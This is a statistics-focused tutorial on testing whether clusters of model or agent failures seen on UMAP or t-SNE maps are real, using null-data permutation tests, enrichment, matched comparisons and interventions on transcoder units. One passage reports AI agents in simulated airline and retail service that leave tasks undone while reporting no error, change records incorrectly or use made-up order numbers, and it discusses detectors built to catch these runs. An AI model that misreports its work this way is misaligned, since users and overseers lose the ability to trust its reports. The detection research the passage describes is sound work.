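The analyst can compute the silhouette score of the clump of 40 using distances in the original features rather than on the map. A high score still doesn't prove that there is a gap. For example, if 400 failures are spread evenly along a single feature, there are no groups, but k-means with K = 2 splits the failures in the middle and the two halves have a silhouette score of 0.63.

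A low silhouette score doesn't rule out groups either, as the earlier example of a tight group inside a ring showed. Gunaratne and colleagues found the same bias with points on five nested spheres. Of the maps they compared, a UMAP map that drew the spheres as separate blobs and lost the nesting had the highest silhouette score.

Looking for the gap directly is better. An obvious method is to draw a line between the centres of two groups and plot where each case falls along it, but with many features this shows a gap even in pure noise. If an analyst randomly splits 400 random cases with 4,096 features into two equal groups, the groups will be about 6.4 standard deviations apart along the line, because each case helped determine its own group's centre. The analyst can avoid this by using half of the cases to find the line and plotting only the other half. Two humps in that plot suggest a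 real gap, while a single hump suggests that the algorithm has split a continuous cloud.

### Scoring a group on the map that suggested it

Another common score is purity, here the average share of a case's nearest neighbours that have the same label. If the labels and the neighbours both come from the map, the result is circular. The even line of 400 failures, artificially cut in the middle, has a purity of 98.6% for 20 neighbours, because only the ten cases on each side of the cut have any neighbours in the other half.

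Yan, Sarabi and colleagues (2026) measured purity on a UMAP map in *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction*. They simulated machines that fail in one of two ways and trained networks to predict how long each machine would last and how it would fail. They then mapped activations from the second-to-last layer and calculated purity from each point's 20 nearest neighbours on the map. Their method had a purity of 0.80. A conventionally trained network had 0.79 when it learned from complete histories and 0.55 when it learned from fragments. Since the two kinds of failure were equally common, purity would be about 0.5 by chance.

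The labels came from the simulation, not the map, so this case is only partly circular. A purity of 0.80 means that position on the map is related to the kind of failure. But the score uses neighbours on the UMAP map, so it doesn't measure how well the network's own features separate the two kinds. The prediction results also suggest that high purity on the map is not evidence of good separation in the features. Yan and colleagues report that with the fragments, both methods were close to chance at telling the two kinds of failure apart, yet their method's purity on the map was as high as with complete histories.

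Repeated measurements could explain part of the discrepancy. If the map included many moments from each machine, a point's nearest neighbours would often be other moments from the same machine, which always have the same label. Yan and colleagues describe the purity scores as visual diagnostics only and don't use them as primary evidence. A stronger purity score would find the neighbours in the original activations and count only those from other machines.

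### Clustering without the map

A group can't be an artefact of the projection if a clustering algorithm also finds it in the original features. Besides colouring the map by these clusters, the analyst can measure how well they match the groups on the map, using the ARI and the share of each group's pairs of points that fall in the same cluster.

*Why Can't I See My Clusters?* gives an example with 735 recordings of people's movements, each with 561 features and one of six activity labels. In UMAP's graph, one activity was mostly separate, with 97% of its link weight inside its own class. The other five were mixed together, two in one set and three in another. The researchers therefore fitted three bell-shaped groups to the original features. These groups had much higher precision than the six activities and matched the clumps on the map better.

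The match is useful evidence, but the rise in precision is not, because merging two labels turns every link between them into a link within one label. That can only raise precision, and giving all the data a single label would raise it to 1. The researchers also chose the number three after looking at the graph that UMAP uses to draw its map, so the two groupings are not fully independent.

Agreement between the clusters found in the original features and those found on the map doesn't prove that a gap exists. If the points were spaced evenly along a line, k-means would split them at the same place in the original features and on a faithful map, giving an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 1 with no gap in the data. To rule this out, the analyst needs to compare the result with what the same procedure finds in data without groups.

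### Running the whole pipeline on null data

The strongest check compares the real score with the scores that the same pipeline produces on null data.

1. Fix the pipeline in advance, including the features, scaling, projection, clustering algorithm and score. Run it on the real failures and record the score, such as the silhouette of the groups in the original features.
2. Make a null dataset of the same size. The simplest way is to shuffle each feature separately across the cases. Each feature keeps all its values, but any tendency of features to go together disappears.
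3. Run the pipeline on the null dataset from the beginning. Draw a new map, find new groups on it and score those groups in the features of the null dataset.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 999 null scores.
5. Count the null scores that match or beat the real one. If there are b of them, p = (b + 1)/(999 + 1).

If 12 of the 999 null runs match or beat the real score, p is 13/1000, or 0.013, because the real data adds 1 to both counts. If the real data were no different from the null data, the real score would be equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so its chance of being in the top 13 would be 13 in 1,000. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact under certain conditions, one of which is that no two shuffles are equivalent and none reproduces the original arrangement. With hundreds of cases, the shuffles will almost certainly meet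 that condition.

Leaving out the extra 1 gives 12/999, or 0.0120, which is slightly too small. The error is worst when no null run beats the real score, because p then comes out as zero instead of 0.001, the smallest possible value with 999 runs. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) notes that many software packages make this mistake.

The pipeline must include every choice the analyst makes on the real data. If the analyst draws maps with 5, 10 and 20 neighbours and keeps the one with the best score, each null run must also draw all three and keep its own best. Testing 20 layers separately also requires a stricter threshold, about 0.05/20 or 0.0025, which a p-value of 0.013 would not meet. The computation is feasible for a small set of failures. PaCMAP took at most four seconds on the 400 photographs of faces, so 999 maps of that size would take at most a little over an hour.

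The test's result can depend on the choice of score. In the cube example, 400 failures occupy four corners, and shuffling each feature separately scatters them over all eight. If the pipeline uses k-means with K = 4, the real data have a perfect silhouette of 1 and the shuffled data score about 0.59, so the test detects the groups. If the pipeline picks the number of groups with the highest silhouette, it finds eight groups in the shuffled data, also with a silhouette of 1. Every null run then ties with the real data, so p is 1.

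The choice of null data matters just as much. Shuffling each feature separately removes all correlations between features, including those from a smooth trend such as increasing difficulty. Real data with such a trend could therefore score higher than every shuffled dataset without containing any groups. The analyst can instead generate null data from a bell-shaped distribution with the same means and covariances as the real features, which keeps straight trends but still assumes a particular shape. Points with a bell-shaped distribution along a line have a silhouette of about 0.55 when the line is cut in half, so the evenly spread line, at 0.63, would probably score higher than nearly all of these null datasets, though it has no groups. A low p-value means only that the real data differ from the chosen null data, and the analyst has to consider whether something other than groups could explain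 the difference.

### FailureScope's 1,000 shuffles

FailureScope includes one of the few null-data tests in published work on groups of language-model failures. Its 25 groups of tasks, based mostly on which models failed them, had a silhouette score of only 0.119, so Saban tested whether that score could arise by chance.

The test shuffled each model's passes and failures across the tasks, which kept every model's overall pass rate but broke the connection between one model's failures and another's. It then recalculated the silhouette with every task still in its original group. Over 1,000 shuffles, the silhouette averaged −0.085 with a standard deviation of 0.011. No shuffle reached the real score of 0.140, so p is 1/1001. The real score differs from the 0.119 reported for 25 groups because the test used a new run of the pipeline, which found 23.

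This is good evidence that the groups reflect something in the data. The same models tend to fail tasks in the same group, more than the models' pass rates alone would produce. But it is not evidence that the tasks fall into 23 or 25 separate groups, because the test did not look for new groups in the shuffled data.

On the even line, k-means splits the 400 failures in half, with a silhouette of 0.63. If an analyst shuffles the values but keeps each failure's cluster label, both halves become random mixtures and the silhouette drops to about zero. All 1,000 shuffles score below 0.63, so p is 1/1001, even though the line has no groups. If the analyst re-clusters after each shuffle, k-means receives the same 400 values in a different order and splits them at the same point, so every shuffle scores 0.63 and p is 1.

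Saban states that the test did not re-cluster the shuffled data because running UMAP and HDBSCAN 1,000 times would take up most of the experimental budget and would not change the qualitative conclusion. But a full test would be needed to establish that the conclusion would not change. The running time may also be manageable. If one run on 1,253 tasks took ten seconds, 1,000 runs would take less than three hours.

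Re-clustering alone would not be enough, because the shuffles also remove two patterns unrelated to separate groups. The first arises because some tasks are harder for nearly every model, which links the models' failures even if difficulty varies smoothly. The second arises because Saban replaced missing results with averages, which gave 626 tasks, half of the total, the same twelve values. If the test shuffled these filled-in values along with the rest, it broke up this block of identical values, and part of the real data's advantage could come from the missing results. A better null would shuffle each model's results only among tasks from the same benchmark and of similar difficulty, then rerun the whole pipeline.

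The silhouette score depends heavily on how the gaps are filled. Using zeros instead of averages raises it from 0.119 to 0.774 and reduces the number of groups to 10. Filling each gap with the task's own average gives 0.775. The higher scores would look far more convincing, but the models' actual results are the same.

FailureScope's evidence on stability is mixed. Saban resampled the tasks 50 times and found an average ARI of 0.99, but kept the features fixed, so this doesn't show whether a different set of models would produce the same groups. The number of groups also varies within the paper. Besides the counts of 25 and 23, an appendix reports between 7 and 10 groups before the pipeline divides the largest ones again. The main text describes only one such division, which splits a single group into two.

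Saban also tested the groups on models that weren't used to form them, a test that is harder to pass by accident. It built groups from 17 models, then used a small sample of tasks to rank the groups by how weak the eighteenth model was on each. Choosing 50 tasks using the groups gave a rank correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for tasks spread evenly over the benchmarks and 0.34 for random tasks. With 100 tasks, spreading them evenly over the benchmarks did slightly better than using the groups (0.76 to 0.74). The groups therefore carry information that transfers to new models, but 25 pieces cut from a smooth range of difficulty could too.

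The same method found six groups in 363 multi-turn conversations, with a silhouette of 0.92. This is not necessarily stronger evidence of groups than the 0.119, because the features recorded only whether each of five models passed or failed, which allows at most 32 patterns. Conversations with the same pattern have identical features, so the shuffled data would probably form tight groups too, as the shuffled cube does. Saban reports no null-data test for these groups and cautions that the two datasets' silhouettes are not directly comparable.

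## Testing whether a group is a distinct kind of failure

Suppose 40 of 200 failures form a group that has passed the checks in the previous section, so they lie apart from the rest in the original features. They may still share only a topic, a typical length or a prompt template, so the analyst needs evidence that they share a cause. The easiest way to start is to read the cases. The most direct evidence comes from changing something in the network or the task and seeing whether the failures stop.

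### Reading the cases blind

A reader can find a theme in almost any set of cases, so a second person should check the theme blind. The first person reads half the group and writes a description of the failure. The second person, who hasn't seen the map, gets the description and 20 other failures in random order, and decides whether each one fits. Ten come from the unread half of the group and ten from outside it. Someone guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time.

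The ten outsiders should resemble the group, because even a vague description can exclude unrelated cases. *ProbeAgent* applies a strict version of this rule to failures of AI agents. A language model explains each failure, and the method groups failures with similar explanations. The model then writes a description of each group and checks it against every member and the 15 most similar failures outside the group. A description passes only if it fits all the members and none of the 15. For example, "stops after computing without delivering the required file" fits an agent that never tried to save its report, but not one that tried and got an error, although the file is missing in both cases.

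ProbeAgent sorted 1,244 failures into 565 groups, and 536 of the groups got a description that passed. The high pass rate is less impressive because 361 of the groups contained a single failure. Only 27 contained failures from more than one configuration of model and software. The same language model wrote and checked the descriptions, so it could have repeated its own mistakes.

A blind test with people addresses the last problem. Two readers each judged 30 failures that the method had not used to form the groups. They saw each failure once with its assigned description and once with the description of a similar group, without knowing which was which. On average they accepted 90.0% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83.3% of the alternatives. With only 30 failures, a score of 90% is compatible with a true rate of about 74% to 97%. Failing to reject an alternative isn't necessarily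 a mistake, because one failure can fit two descriptions. The sample included only failures that the method had assigned to a group, so the test doesn't show how well the descriptions cover the rest.

People can also recognise groups that have little to do with failing. In *TopoMap*, De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella (2026) grouped a network's inputs by their own properties, such as pixels, rather than by the network's internal features. (TopoMap++ is a different method.) They tried many combinations of projection and clustering algorithm, trained a classifier to tell each combination's groups apart, and kept the combination for which the classifier did best on the hardest pair of groups. For the MNIST digits, this gave 90 groups with a silhouette score of only 0.065, but the classifier was right 94.1% of the time even on the hardest pair.

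De Vita and colleagues tested whether people agreed with the classifier by showing participants 15 examples from each of two groups and asking them to sort new images between the two. People's performance correlated with the classifier's at 0.735 across 30 pairs of MNIST groups. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.351 and not statistically significant (p = 0.057). The participants said they had sorted the digits mainly by value, boldness and slant. A group of bold digits is easy to recognise as a kind of image, but it may not be a kind of failure, because the network may read bold digits well.

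A classifier or a person can also learn an arbitrary boundary. If 400 failures were spread evenly along a line and an analyst split them at the middle, both could tell the halves apart almost perfectly. Accurate sorting therefore shows only that a description is usable. Evidence that the group is real has to come from the tests in the previous section.

### Comparing the group with matched successes

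Suppose the readers agree that the group of 40 consists of failures on prompts that contain a table, and 30 of the 40 prompts do contain one. The analyst then matches each failure with a success that has the same topic and template and a similar length. If 29 of the 40 matched successes also have a table in the prompt, tables may explain why the cases lie together but not why the model fails.

If only 12 of the successes contain a table, the idea is more promising. Pairs in which both prompts or neither prompt has a table don't help measure the difference. Suppose only the failure has a table in 22 pairs, and only the success does in four. If tables made no difference, these 26 pairs would tend to split evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 1,900 trials.

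In a paired comparison, the number of pairs that differ matters more than the total number of pairs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compared two ways of locating an agent's mistake in 58 failed runs. The two methods disagreed about the correct step in only three runs, so although one method was right all three times, the p-value was 0.25.

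Naagarajan and Streif mainly study silent failure, in which an agent leaves a task undone but reports no error. The agents served simulated airline and retail customers. They averaged the activations over the steps of successful runs and scored each new run by how far its most unusual step was from that average. On 660 runs, only 64 of which succeeded, this detector had an AUROC of 0.787.

Some of that performance came from transcript length. Failing airline agents worked longer before giving up, so length alone had an AUROC of 0.740 on the airline runs. On the retail runs it had an AUROC of 0.456, because failures were slightly shorter than successes. When Naagarajan and Streif used regression to remove the part of each score that length could predict, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.679. Like matching, this controls for length, but it uses all runs at once instead of pairs and assumes that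 scores rise or fall steadily with the logarithm of length.

Another comparison excluded every run in which a tool had returned an error, so that the detector couldn't use those errors to identify failures. The AUROC was 0.624 on the remaining 73 failures and 62 successes, which came from a partly different set of runs. An analyst who finds a group of silent failures on a map of these activations should expect a similar loss after matching.

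Matching can also hide the cause of a failure. If long prompts make a model stop following its instructions, the failures will look much like successes of the same length, and length will seem irrelevant. It makes sense to match first on topic, template and source, then repeat the comparison with and without matching on length.

### Enrichment

A property is enriched in a group if it is more common there than among the other cases. Looking for enrichment lets an analyst check many properties quickly, including ones that nobody noticed while reading. Suppose that 50 of the 200 failures have a table in the prompt. If tables had no connection with the group of 40, about 10 of its failures should have one (40 × 50/200). In fact 30 do, which is three times as many as expected.

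The chance of exactly k such failures in a random group of 40 is

C(50, k) × C(150, 40 − k) / C(200, 40)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from n. Adding up the values from k = 30 to k = 40 gives about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, so chance is not a serious explanation. A count of 15 would have had a probability of 0.036, which is low enough to pass the usual 5% threshold.

Although 30 of the group's 40 members contain a table, tables don't define the group. The other ten members have no table, and 20 failures with a table lie outside the group. The analyst should read those ten members and 20 outside failures next. If the ten members contain long lists of numbers, for example, the group's shared difficulty may be keeping track of many values.

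The calculation treats the failures as independent. If the 30 failures with tables come from three prompts, each paraphrased ten times, they are closer to three pieces of evidence than to 30. The analyst can correct for this by keeping one case per prompt or, in a shuffling test, by moving all the paraphrases of a prompt together. Enrichment compares failures only with other failures, so it can't replace the comparison with successes.

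### The cost of searching

An analyst usually tests many properties across several groups. Six groups and 20 properties make 120 tests, and at the 5% level about six will be false hits even if no property is related to any group. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false hit would be 99.8%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/120, or about 0.0004. The example's group of 40 would then need at least 20 failures with tables instead of 15, so its count of 30 still passes easily. The Holm correction is slightly less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/120, the next smallest with 0.05/119, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

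The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of hits that are false, which suits an analyst drawing up a list of candidates. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × i/120, where i is its position. That p-value and all those before it count as hits. If it is tenth in the list, the cut-off is 0.0042, ten times the Bonferroni threshold.

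Naagarajan and Streif used both approaches. They planned three main tests in advance and applied the Holm correction to them. They also compared methods of locating a mistake, in agents' runs and in solutions to maths problems, with simple rules that ignore the content, such as always naming the last step. The method seemed to beat the best simple rule in eight of 30 comparisons, and in six after the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. All six involved language models judging maths solutions, and none of the methods that the researchers ran on agents' runs passed this test. They treated their other tests as exploratory, and note that several with p-values near 0.04 would not remain significant after a correction.

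The count of tests has to include everything the analyst looked at. An analyst who colours a map by 20 properties and follows up the one that looks interesting has searched all 20. If the analyst does this on three maps with 18 different groups in total, there are 360 tests, one for each property in each group.

The same problem is much larger when searching through SAE units, because the best of several thousand units will look good by luck. Naagarajan and Streif looked for units that were often active in failing steps and almost never in successful ones. To allow for luck, they compared these units with random directions. They found very few such units, and these separated failures from successes no better than the best of an equal number of random directions. For the airline and retail agent, the best single unit had an AUROC of 0.63, while the distance using all the activations had 0.80.

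### Testing a group on the data that formed it

After finding two groups, an analyst may test which features differ between them. The test will almost certainly find a difference in the features used to form the groups, even if the failures have no real groups. Suppose 400 failures have one feature that follows a single bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a clustering algorithm splits them near the middle, the upper half will have a mean of about 0.8 and the lower half a mean of about −0.8, and a standard t-test will give a p-value below 10⁻⁸⁰. The t-test is valid only if the groups were defined without using the feature, but the algorithm used it to create them.

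Splitting the data doesn't solve this problem by itself. If the analyst finds the groups in 200 of the failures and assigns each of the other 200 to the group with the nearer centre, the same difference appears again because the assignment uses the same feature.

A better approach is to test something that wasn't used to form the groups, such as properties of the prompt or labels from readers who don't know the groupings. Leaving out one feature and testing it afterwards is weaker, because one of the remaining features may nearly duplicate it. Another option is the null-data test from the previous section, with the size of the difference as the score. Selective inference methods correct the p-value for the clustering step, but they rely on assumptions about the data and work only with particular algorithms.

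Splitting the data helps when the analyst is choosing among properties that were not used in the clustering. The analyst can use half of the failures to find which of the 20 properties is most enriched in a group, and the other half to test only that property. This replaces 20 tests with one, but leaves a smaller sample for it. Naagarajan and Streif similarly choose the best of three simple rules on one half of the runs and score it on the other half.

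Even a small overlap between fitting and testing data can inflate a detector's score. In an earlier set of 165 runs, the activation detector's reference was the average of only 21 successful runs. Its AUROC fell from 0.842 to 0.781 when Naagarajan and Streif left each success out of the average it was compared with.

### Acting wrongly or giving up

A division into kinds of failure can be sensible and easy to describe but explain nothing. On the same 165 runs, a detector that used text embeddings did about as well as the one that used activations. Naagarajan and Streif considered whether the two tied because each was better at detecting a different kind of failure. In 82 of the 144 failures, the agent changed a record incorrectly. These transcripts read like normal work, so activations should detect the failures better than text. In the other 62, the agent gave up, often by handing the customer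 to a human. Giving up produces distinctive wording, so text should do better.

They split the failures and scored each part against all 21 successes.

| Failures | Number | AUROC from activations | AUROC from text | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acted wrongly | 82 | 0.902 | 0.938 | 0.39 |
| Gave up | 62 | 0.763 | 0.750 | 0.80 |

The two detectors were about equally good on both parts, and the small differences were the opposite of what was predicted. The division therefore doesn't explain the tie, although with only 21 successes, the test could have missed a moderate difference between the detectors. The division may still matter for other purposes, because both detectors were better at spotting the agents that acted wrongly.

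Naagarajan and Streif attribute the tie to the small number of successful runs. Another of their comparisons suggests that the tie depended more on which model played the customer. When they replaced GPT-4o with an open model, the text detector's score fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while the activation detector's rose from 0.781 to 0.810. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.005), although there were only 13 successes.

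An analyst could also easily mistake the failures that only one detector flags for a distinct kind. At one threshold, the activation detector flagged 18 failures that the text detector missed, including well-formed requests with made-up order numbers. The text detector flagged 28 that the activation detector missed, including short hand-offs to a human. Of these 46 failures, 44 came from the retail runs, compared with about 35 if the disagreements had followed retail's share of all failures. Only five retail runs had succeeded, and Naagarajan and Streif think that the disagreements came from this shortage of reference runs rather than from the type of detector.

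### Predicting new failures

If a group is a kind of failure, its description should also fit failures that were not used in writing it. ProbeAgent set aside a quarter of its failures before forming any groups. A language model then read the group descriptions and assigned each of the set-aside failures to a group or to none. It also judged 88.5% of the assigned failures to have the same mechanism as a chosen member of their group.

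This figure leaves out the failures that matched no description, and it can be high even when the groups are broad. In a test on 961 failures, ProbeAgent removed its requirement that members of a group be more similar to each other than to failures outside it. One group then contained 650 of the failures, but agreement fell only from 91.8% to 78.0%.

ProbeAgent provides a harder test of a suspected cause by building new tasks that keep the triggering condition but change the subject, data or output format. For example, if an agent forgot to save a spreadsheet after analysing it, a new task might ask it to query a database and save the answer in another format. The method counts the error as a habit of the agent if it recurs in at least two thirds of the new tasks, with a minimum of three tasks.

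Of the 94 explanations that received enough new tasks, only 20 met this standard. Another 26 errors recurred less often, and 48 never recurred, even though the model that wrote each explanation had the full record of a real failure. In those 48 cases, either the explanation was wrong or the error depended on details of the original task. Only 33 of the 565 groups contain a failure whose explanation met the standard, and 404 contain no failure whose explanation was tested this way.

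Errors that happen only some of the time can also meet the standard fairly easily, because the agent typically gets three attempts at each task and one occurrence is enough. An error with a 30% chance per attempt would recur in at least two of three tasks 73% of the time. All the new tasks also contain the suspected trigger, so a recurring error doesn't show that the trigger matters. To test that, the analyst would need to add tasks without the trigger and check that the error becomes rarer.

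De Vita and colleagues tested their groups on faulty versions of each network, which they made by changing its training, for example by removing some of the data or using a different learning rate. They then ranked the groups by the share of their inputs that the faulty network got wrong more often than the original did. Starting from the top, they added groups until the difference in overall performance was statistically significant. On average, this took about 9% of the test inputs. A random set of the same size detected the fault only 65% of the time.

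The corresponding figure for the groups is 100%, but only because the procedure keeps adding groups until it succeeds. It also ranks the groups using the errors it is trying to detect. Random groups ranked this way would also do better than a single random set. A fairer test would rank the groups using some of the inputs and measure detection on the rest, then do the same with random groups of equal size.

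The errors could also concentrate in certain groups because those inputs are hard. De Vita and colleagues point out that a change to the whole training process may cause the most errors on inputs that were already difficult to learn. Several unrelated faults could then produce errors in the same group, so the group would be a poor guide to the cause.

### Circuit-based Reasoning Verification

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) combines a map, a prediction test and an intervention. Its method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification, looks for wrong steps in the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B.

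The researchers first replaced one component in every layer of the model with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that uses a few active units out of many to imitate what the component does to its input. For each reasoning step, they traced how the tokens and active units influenced the model's output. This produced an attribution graph, a network whose weighted lines show the strength of each influence. They kept the parts responsible for most of the influence and computed statistics such as the number of active units, their average strength, how many were in each layer, and how densely they were connected. A classifier used these statistics to predict whether the step was wrong.

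On artificial arithmetic problems, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.765 for the best rival method. It scored 0.759 on logic problems and 0.702 on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Even on arithmetic, where it did best, the classifier would be hard to use as an alarm because only 1.2% of the steps were wrong. A threshold that caught 95% of the wrong steps would also flag 37% of the correct ones, so about 97% of the flags would be false.

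Two checks make it less likely that the classifier relied on something trivial. When Zhao and colleagues compared arithmetic problems with the same number of operations, the classifier still outperformed the other methods, so difficulty as measured by the number of operations doesn't explain its advantage. Their main features came from the last token of each finished step, so they could partly reflect the wording of a wrong step. With features from just before the step, the AUROC on arithmetic was still 0.860.

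The classifier could detect many of the errors, but they did not form a separate group on the maps. On a PCA map of the features, the wrong steps formed a dense region inside the wider region of correct steps, and a t-SNE map looked similar. Zhao and colleagues interpret many of the errors as near misses, where the computation was much like that of a correct step. They also point to an area that contained only correct steps, but part of that area could be empty of errors because errors were rare. Plotting a random sample of correct steps, equal in number to the wrong ones, would show how much empty space to expect from the small number of points alone.

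The classifiers transferred poorly between tasks. The one trained on arithmetic scored 0.570 on GSM8K, and the one trained on GSM8K scored 0.551 on arithmetic. The one trained on logic problems scored 0.696 on arithmetic but 0.444 on GSM8K, which is worse than guessing. A classifier trained on all three tasks scored 0.905 on arithmetic and 0.706 on GSM8K, close to the classifiers trained on each task alone. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks leave different patterns in the graph.

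Weak transfer could mean that there are several kinds of failure, but it could also arise because correct steps differ between tasks. If a correct GSM8K step normally has more active units than a correct arithmetic step, a classifier trained on arithmetic will use the wrong threshold for GSM8K, even if errors change the count in the same way in both tasks. Scaling the features separately within each task before testing the transfer would help distinguish the two explanations.

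### What one corrected calculation proves

Zhao and colleagues then tried to correct an error. When asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the remaining 7, and answered 105. The classifier flagged the multiplication as wrong, and the features pointed to an unusually active unit in the last layer's transcoder, number 91814, which was strongly associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this unit to zero and ran the step again, the model added 14 and 7, multiplied the result by 7, and got the correct answer, 147.

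They corrected a second error by making a unit associated with multiplication more active. For −(5 + 4 × 9), the model had subtracted 41 from −1 and answered −42. After the change, it multiplied 41 by −1 and gave the correct answer, −41.

In the first correction, changing one unit was enough to correct the model's next step on this problem. No map or classifier can show this, because it required changing the unit while keeping the prompt and the earlier steps the same. But it doesn't prove that the unit's activity was abnormal. Turning off a unit that promotes multiplication should make the model less likely to multiply, whatever caused the original mistake, and here the correct step happened to be an addition.

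It also doesn't show that other errors have the same cause. Even if the researchers had picked one error at random and corrected it, the true success rate could be as low as 5%, since a method with that rate would still succeed on the first try one time in 20. They presented the two corrections as case studies rather than a random sample, and described the result as a proof of concept. The Mountain Car correction had the same limitation, because Remman and Lekkas tested each change from only one starting point.

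To test a whole group, the analyst should choose the intervention using some of the group's failures, then apply it unchanged to cases that were not used to choose it.

| Cases | Change | Result if the group shares the cause |
|---|---|---|
| New failures from the group | The chosen intervention | Many become correct |
| Failures from other groups | The chosen intervention | Few become correct |
| New failures from the group | An equally large change to a random unit | Few become correct |
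| New failures from the group | None, only a second run | Few become correct |
| Matched successes | The chosen intervention | Nearly all stay correct |

The second run is needed because a model that samples its answers at random will sometimes get a failed problem right on another try. The matched successes help show whether an intervention has swapped one error for another. For example, a model that multiplies less often will make fewer premature multiplications, but it may also add where it should multiply.

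Suppose the intervention corrects 14 of 20 new failures from the group and 3 of 20 from other groups. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about once in 1,000 trials, so the group probably differs from the others in something the intervention affects. If it corrects 14 of 20 from each set, the intervention may still be useful, but the result is no evidence that the group is a separate kind of failure.
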